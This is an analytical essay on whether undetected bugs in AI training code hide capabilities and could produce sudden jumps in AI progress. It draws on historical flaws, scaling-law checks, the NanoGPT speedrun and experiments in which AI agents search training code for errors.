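Forecasters have to allow for flaws that nobody has found, in methods that most people may have given up on, while an evaluator who suspects a flaw has a model to test. If such flaws often hide large abilities, AI could improve suddenly, with no sign of it in earlier results, but if they mostly hide small ones, fixing them is just part of the ordinary trend.

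### The argument for progress without warning

In 2021, when OpenAI's first Codex programming model was new, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a case for expecting sudden improvement. Gwern began by comparing the work of maintaining a large company's software with that of writing a program to train a neural network. Maintenance mostly means handling odd cases, and a tool that is right 99% of the time may save little work if a person still has to check everything it does. The training program is much simpler and may need only a few hundred lines, because the complicated part ends up in the network's weights. Gwern cited an estimate that a once-leading image recognition network takes 1,032 bits to describe, about as much as 129 typed characters.

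In Gwern's account, many breakthroughs changed only a few of those lines, such as by using a better rule for the starting weights, replacing the sigmoid with the ReLU, or adding the shortcut in a residual network. Usefulness also tends to increase suddenly. A speech transcription program may be worthless at a 10% error rate but worth having at 5%. A system could therefore be almost complete and still useless, and people might get "no warning signs before that last 1-line fix".

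Gwern has also cited R2D2 as a case of a bug crippling an ability, and connected it with Karpathy's observation that neural networks tend to work despite their programmers' mistakes. Gwern expects such bugs to matter more in systems that improve themselves. Such a system might look for years like a beautiful idea that fails in practice, until fixing one bug lets each improvement speed up the next.

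The historical examples are weaker than they sound, since better starting weights improved results on photographs only slightly and residual connections didn't correct a mistake. An idea that can be described briefly may also take a long time to find. There are 2^1,032 possible descriptions of 1,032 bits, and the estimate assumes a reader who already knows the field. But Gwern's point about warning still holds, because it requires only that the last step be small, and the steps before it could have taken decades.

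*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, names this kind of argument and distinguishes it from the idea of a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough that AI still lacks. A missing gear can be a minor part. The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of sudden and dangerous advances in AI, as writing that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests poor long-term memory as a possible example. AI systems might lag in memory and then improve sharply "once the last piece clicks into place".

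Human evolution is a poor analogy for a missing gear, the last part that makes a nearly finished system work. People who expect a jump in AI progress often cite evolution because humans can do so much that chimpanzees cannot. But every one of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so evolution could never keep a nearly finished but useless brain until the last part arrived. Engineers do leave nearly finished systems unused whenever they abandon a method that contains an undetected bug.

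### Whether one missing component could cause a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examined about ten arguments of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. The analysis measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare in every technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five such jumps.

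One argument for expecting a large jump in AI progress is that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm, which someone could discover in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument would need a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions, or that simple inventions cause jumps more often than the record suggests.

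Another argument for a sudden jump is that some things, such as word processors, are useless when half finished. AI Impacts answered that humans show that imperfect general intelligence works. It added that if the first AGI could transform the economy, the change would also appear in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that important measures like this seldom jump.

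AI Impacts also considered technologies that become much more valuable once they pass a performance threshold. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that speed. When the new gun arrives, its bullets are much faster but its value for money hardly changes, because the higher cost offsets most of the gain in usefulness. AI Impacts described this as a theoretical argument and didn't know how well the evidence supported it.

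The reply works much less well for hidden flaws. Gun makers know that speed matters and how much of it they need. A note on Issa Rice's wiki raises the question of whether the reasoning assumes that people can locate the threshold in advance, which they can't do when a bug is undiscovered. Nobody spends a fortune to reach the corrected version of a program they believe is correct. Once someone notices the error, fixing it may take only an afternoon, so there is very little effort to offset the gain.

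AI Impacts later extended its history of jumps to 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that each contributed between ten and a hundred years. The ten include nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives. The organization's researcher had expected fewer jumps, though she still considered them uncommon.

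The closest parallel to an almost complete but useless system is crossing the Atlantic by air. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for the crossing, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so years of progress in speed entered the record in one day. Someone who followed only the crossing times would have had no warning, but someone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the change coming. The AI Impacts history makes the same observation about the first intercontinental missiles.

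A forecaster can sometimes detect hidden flaws in an AI system by measuring its parts as well as its final score. For instance, the memory test on R2D2 exposed a difference that did not show up in the Ms. Pac-Man scores. This helps only if somebody thinks to measure the right part.

### The argument that small ideas rarely have large effects

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the view that AI progress is gradual in a debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He argued that in technology generally, making something much better usually takes a lot of work, and the larger the reward, the more people are already working on it. A small idea with an enormous effect is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed in a crowded field. He thought the Wright brothers could get so far ahead partly because few people were trying to build aeroplanes, since the first ones were worth so little.

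Christiano also expects warning signs, because before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody should have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. Yudkowsky replied that similar technology need not have similar effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but was useless as a source of power. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined mostly existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go.

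People who think AI progress is gradual can usually find some measure on which even AlphaGo improved smoothly. Critics object that finding such a measure afterward is easy and doesn't help forecasters much, because they have to choose which measure to trust in advance.

Another argument for Christiano's side is that people will probably add a missing ingredient early if it is easy to add and very valuable, so whatever is holding AI back at a given moment is more likely to be something difficult. As with the gun, this assumes that people know the ingredient is missing. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well a field with many researchers can find faults it has no particular reason to suspect.

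The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of how progress looks when many people work on one short program. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics cards. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, so the average record was only about 4.6% faster than the one before.

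A METR researcher used an AI programming tool to help sort the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as moving to a newer software library or adapting a known technique, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of them was Muon, a new optimizer that developers later used in much larger models. The researcher also grouped the techniques by origin. Those imported unchanged from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6.

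These figures fit Christiano's picture well, but the contest is evidence on only part of the question. It began with a program that already worked, so it could not have revealed a flaw that makes an entire method look hopeless. And because every record is for reaching the same loss, the record times cannot show a sudden change in what a model is useful for.

### The earlier cases compared

Christiano's view roughly implies that flaws which survive for years among many users should hide little ability, and that large hidden abilities should turn up either quickly or in neglected areas.

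| Flaw | Time before the correction | Gain from correcting it | People in a position to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and sigmoid in deep networks | Roughly 15 to 20 years | Over 40% fewer errors on one artificial task, 2 to 3 points on photographs | A small field |
| Low forget-gate bias in LSTMs | 15 years after the advice appeared | 1 or 2 points on ordinary tasks, far more over long lags | A small field, later a large one |
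| Missing division in word2vec | 7 years | 4.2 points, or 1.5 with much more text | Very many users |
| Weight decay in Adam | About 3 years | 15% fewer errors on small photographs | Very many users |
| Missing bias correction in BERT's optimizer | Under 2 years | Over 16 points for an average run (with longer training), 0.7 to 3.6 for the best | Very many users |
| Zero start state in replay | 3 to 4 years | At most 3.3 times the Atari median, including the effect of adding an LSTM | A few research groups |
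| Faulty advice on model size | 2 years | An estimated 3.7-fold saving in computation | A few companies with large budgets |
| Averaging of unequal batches | At least 3 years | No measured gain in ability | Very many users |
| Marigold's starting time step | Under a year | 5 to 6 times faster than a ten-step run | One group and its users |
| R1 template on a Qwen maths model | Months | From 0% to 38% on maths problems | Very many researchers |

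The prediction mostly holds. The word2vec and batch-averaging errors lasted for years in popular software, but neither hid much capability. Researchers found the wrong template, which hid a great deal, within months. The LSTM's forget gate is the clearest example of a long-lived flaw with a large effect, though the effect was large mainly on tasks with long lags, which most users never tried.

The advice on model size doesn't fit this pattern well. The companies that followed it were spending enormous sums and had strong reason to check it, yet the mistake lasted two years. Perhaps the number of people looking matters less than whether anyone repeats the original experiment. Word2vec had a vast number of users, but only a few of them derived the gradient themselves.

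The table is weak evidence for any general rule. Nobody has counted the people in the last column, so its entries are rough judgements. The gains are in different units, and several come from corrections made together with other changes.

The model-size case can at least be put on AI Impacts' scale. In separate analyses that METR cites, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach estimate that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. At that rate, a 3.7-fold saving equals 2.5 to 2.8 years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require a 110- to 200-fold saving. Of the cases in the table, only Marigold's headline speed-up of about 200 times is in that range, and that figure depends on a very slow baseline.

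### Which flaws get noticed

Well-known cases exaggerate the typical gain from fixing a bug because people are more likely to retell dramatic recoveries. A fix that takes a model from 0% to 38% gets a paper, while one that adds 0.3% to a score is only recorded in a software project's change log. There is also a bias the other way, because a company that finds an embarrassing and expensive mistake in its private training code has little reason to publish it.

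The shorter times near the bottom of the table don't show that the field has become better at finding its mistakes. Recent flaws look short-lived partly because the long-lived ones are still undiscovered. Marigold's flaw dates from 2023, so it could have lasted three years at most by now. If another flaw from 2023 lasts 15 years, nobody will write about it until 2038.

Comparing two independent searches gives a crude estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a program and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer also found a quarter of all the flaws, the program has about 60. Together the reviewers found 30, so about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find, both reviewers will tend to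 find the same easy ones, and the true total will be higher.

Failed corrections are missing from the record too. METR warns that a list of speedrun records contains only ideas that worked and doesn't show how many others people tried. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a full count from a two-day run in which Karpathy let an AI agent experiment with the training of a small language model. Of about 700 experiments, 20 produced improvements worth keeping, or just under 3%. A small change to a reasonably well-tuned program will probably fail, even if many famous breakthroughs were small changes.

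A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. METR notes that the speedrun's model has 124 million weights, and that training one with over 100 billion is probably very different. It also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest savings in computation have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. The harm from a flaw could grow with scale too, so a flaw that is nearly harmless in every small test could do serious harm in the one large run that is too expensive to repeat.

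### Predicting the loss before a large run

Developers can partly guard against this by training several small models, fitting a scaling law to the results and using it to predict the loss of a large one. If the large model's loss is clearly higher than predicted, something may be wrong with the run.

Suppose that no model can get below a loss of 1.70, and that each tenfold increase in computation removes 15% of the loss above that floor. Three small runs might then give these results:

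| Computation | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.50 | 3.20 |
| 10 units | 1.28 | 2.98 |
| 100 units | 1.08 | 2.78 |
| 1,000 units (predicted) | 0.92 | 2.62 |

If the large run ends at 2.78, it has learned no more than a run with a tenth of the computation. Without a prediction, 2.78 would look like success, because it is lower than the loss of most of the earlier runs. The prediction gives the developer a point of comparison, which most of the earlier cases lacked. It also helps the developer find the cause by looking for what changed between the small runs and the large one, such as the number format, the learning rate or the number of chips.

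Predictions of a model's loss have to be accurate because even small gaps between predicted and actual loss matter. In the 2020 scaling study, doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. By that rule, a loss 1% too high is equivalent to losing about 13% of the model's weights. Researchers could easily mistake a gap of that size for an inaccuracy in the predicted curve.

The method cannot detect a flaw that all the runs share. If the same mistake raises every loss by a similar proportion, the points still lie on a smooth curve, and the large run's loss matches the developer's forecast. The curve can also look right when it contains errors that nearly cancel, as in the 2020 study. Comparing the curve with one that another group made using different code is more likely to expose a shared mistake.

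A correct loss also doesn't guarantee that the model will show its abilities. Developers calculate the loss inside the training program, so it can't reveal a fault in the servers, an unsuitable prompt or a grader that misses right answers. For example, the Qwen model scored very differently with and without the R1 template, even though its weights, and therefore its training loss, were the same. The loss is even harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because it depends on the agent's own changing estimates and on the situations it happens to reach. A low loss can simply mean that a bad player has become good at predicting its own bad results.

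### Counting a bug fix as progress

AI forecasts often depend on how fast AI software is improving. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) distinguish two kinds of improvement. Efficiency improvements let a new system match an older one with less computation, while capability improvements let it do new things or do existing tasks better. Efficiency is easier to measure. They cite OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image recognition program at a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

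On this measure, a bug fix counts as progress if it reduces the computation needed, whether or not it contains a new idea. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what people can build, but the measured rate of progress depends on the starting date. Suppose a method needs 100 units of computation, and an error introduced in 2024 raises this to 125. By 2026, someone has fixed the error and added a new technique, and the method needs 80. Measured from just after the error, efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.56, or 25% a year. Measured from just before it, the factor is 1.25, or about 12% a year. Starting just after the error roughly doubles the apparent rate of progress, even though the error added nothing to what people knew how to do.

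An estimate of progress should therefore compare the best working version at each date and treat a repaired slip as a return to the earlier level. An inherited default is harder to handle. Apart from a few early copies, there was no better version of word2vec's faulty training scheme, and nobody had published a better rule for model size than the one from 2020. Correcting such a flaw improves on everything that came before, so the estimate should count the gain as progress.

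Estimates of progress also depend on what is measured. Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates agree on the yearly fall in computation, but Whitfill puts the total speed-up on fixed hardware since 2019 at 707 times, while Gundlach puts the fall in cost at about 75 times. Whitfill's figure includes techniques that carry out the same operations faster. A fall in computation of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years, so much of the 707 must come from faster operations. A bug that wastes time but not operations would affect Whitfill's total without changing the number of operations.

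These measures may miss capability improvements altogether. Eth and Davidson ask how anyone should quantify the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which largely consisted of modifying the model to hold a useful conversation and giving it a convenient interface. A repair that makes a useless model useful poses the same problem, because the older version might never reach the new score however much computation it used, and the computation saved would then be infinite.

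Forecasts also depend on whether there will still be flaws to fix. If programmers keep making mistakes at a steady rate and others keep finding them, the trend already includes the gains from fixing them, and a forecaster can extend it as usual. But if a year's progress came from fixing old mistakes, the next year's may be slower. Eth and Davidson compare the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers to judge whether progress could accelerate if AI systems did all the research. Their argument assumes smooth growth and doesn't depend on sudden jumps. But if some past progress came from fixing a limited number of old errors, their calculation would make future research look more productive than it will be.

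The possibility of a rare, large surprise has little effect on the forecast for any one year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone removes a flaw and cuts the computation needed to a quarter. This raises the average yearly improvement by only about 7%, but the chance of at least one such surprise over ten years is 40%. Someone planning for a decade should therefore allow for it, even if last year's trend doesn't reflect it.

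### AI systems that search training code

Flaws last so long partly because people are slow at reading code line by line, trying small changes and repeating each test. AI agents can do this work all night. In Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, an agent worked on nanochat, his small program for training a language model. The agent changed the training code, trained the model for up to five minutes and kept the change if the loss on held-out text fell. It then started again from the improved version.

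In Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training*, Karpathy reports that about 20 changes his agent found on a smaller model also worked together on one with twice as many layers. They cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand and was surprised that the agent found so much.

Some of the changes corrected oversights. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on the others. Nanochat scaled vectors to a standard length before comparing them, which limits how far their match scores can differ, but it lacked a multiplier to spread the scores out again, so the model spread its attention too thinly. If two scores can differ by at most 2, for example, the best match gets at most e², or about 7, times the weight of the worst. A multiplier of 3 raises this limit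 to e⁶, or about 400. The agent also found unsuitable settings for the running averages in AdamW and a group of weights that had no regularization.

These flaws are much like the ones in older programs, but none seems to have hidden a large ability. If the 20 changes had contributed equally, each would have saved about 0.6% of the training time. Critics of the experiment pointed out that many of the changes adjusted numbers that ordinary automatic tuning could also have found. The missing multiplier better shows what an agent adds, because a tuning program can only adjust settings already in the code.

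Some of the 700 results must have been due to luck. If no change had any real effect and each had a 5% chance of looking helpful, about 35 would have passed. The improvement in the larger model is good evidence that many of the 20 changes really helped, though it doesn't show which. Five-minute runs also favour changes that help early in training and may not help later.

The speedrun allows a more direct comparison with people. By March 2026, four of its 77 records credited an AI agent together with a human. METR judged all four to be real but not deep improvements, and added that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the humans guided the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computation the agents used.

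One of the four agents, Dualverse AI's Station, found a true silent flaw. A setting called the window size had stopped having any effect because the compiled version of the code, which runs faster, ignored it. Contestants had missed this for months, although they were competing to save seconds. METR doesn't give the gain from this discovery alone. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can find an error that motivated experts overlooked.

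Other tests suggest that agents up to early 2026 were better at searching through known options than at inventing new ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested only whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made in the speedrun. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* reports that three agents, including autoresearch, mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made over several months. Prime Intellect, an AI company that released the logs of about 10,000 runs, found that agents were very good at testing settings and combining known methods, but struggled to think of new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One model kept stopping, and another ran continuously but could spend hours on the same few settings.

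If AI agents are bad at coming up with new ideas, that matters less for finding flaws than for most research. An agent doesn't need a new theory to notice that a program ignores a setting or divides by the wrong number. Newer models also seem to be getting better at this. Anthropic tried two models on its Claude Code bug, and only the newer one found it.

If agents become reliable at finding and fixing mistakes, they could quickly clear a backlog of old ones, and progress would speed up for a while and then slow again. The size of the speedup would depend on how much capability those mistakes are holding back, which nobody can measure beforehand. Agents also write a growing amount of new code, which contains new mistakes, and an agent that reviews its own code may miss the same mistakes it missed while writing it. The companies with the best agents would probably be the first to find their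 own flaws. Outsiders who saw only the published results would then see a sudden improvement, even if people inside the company had seen a long series of small repairs.
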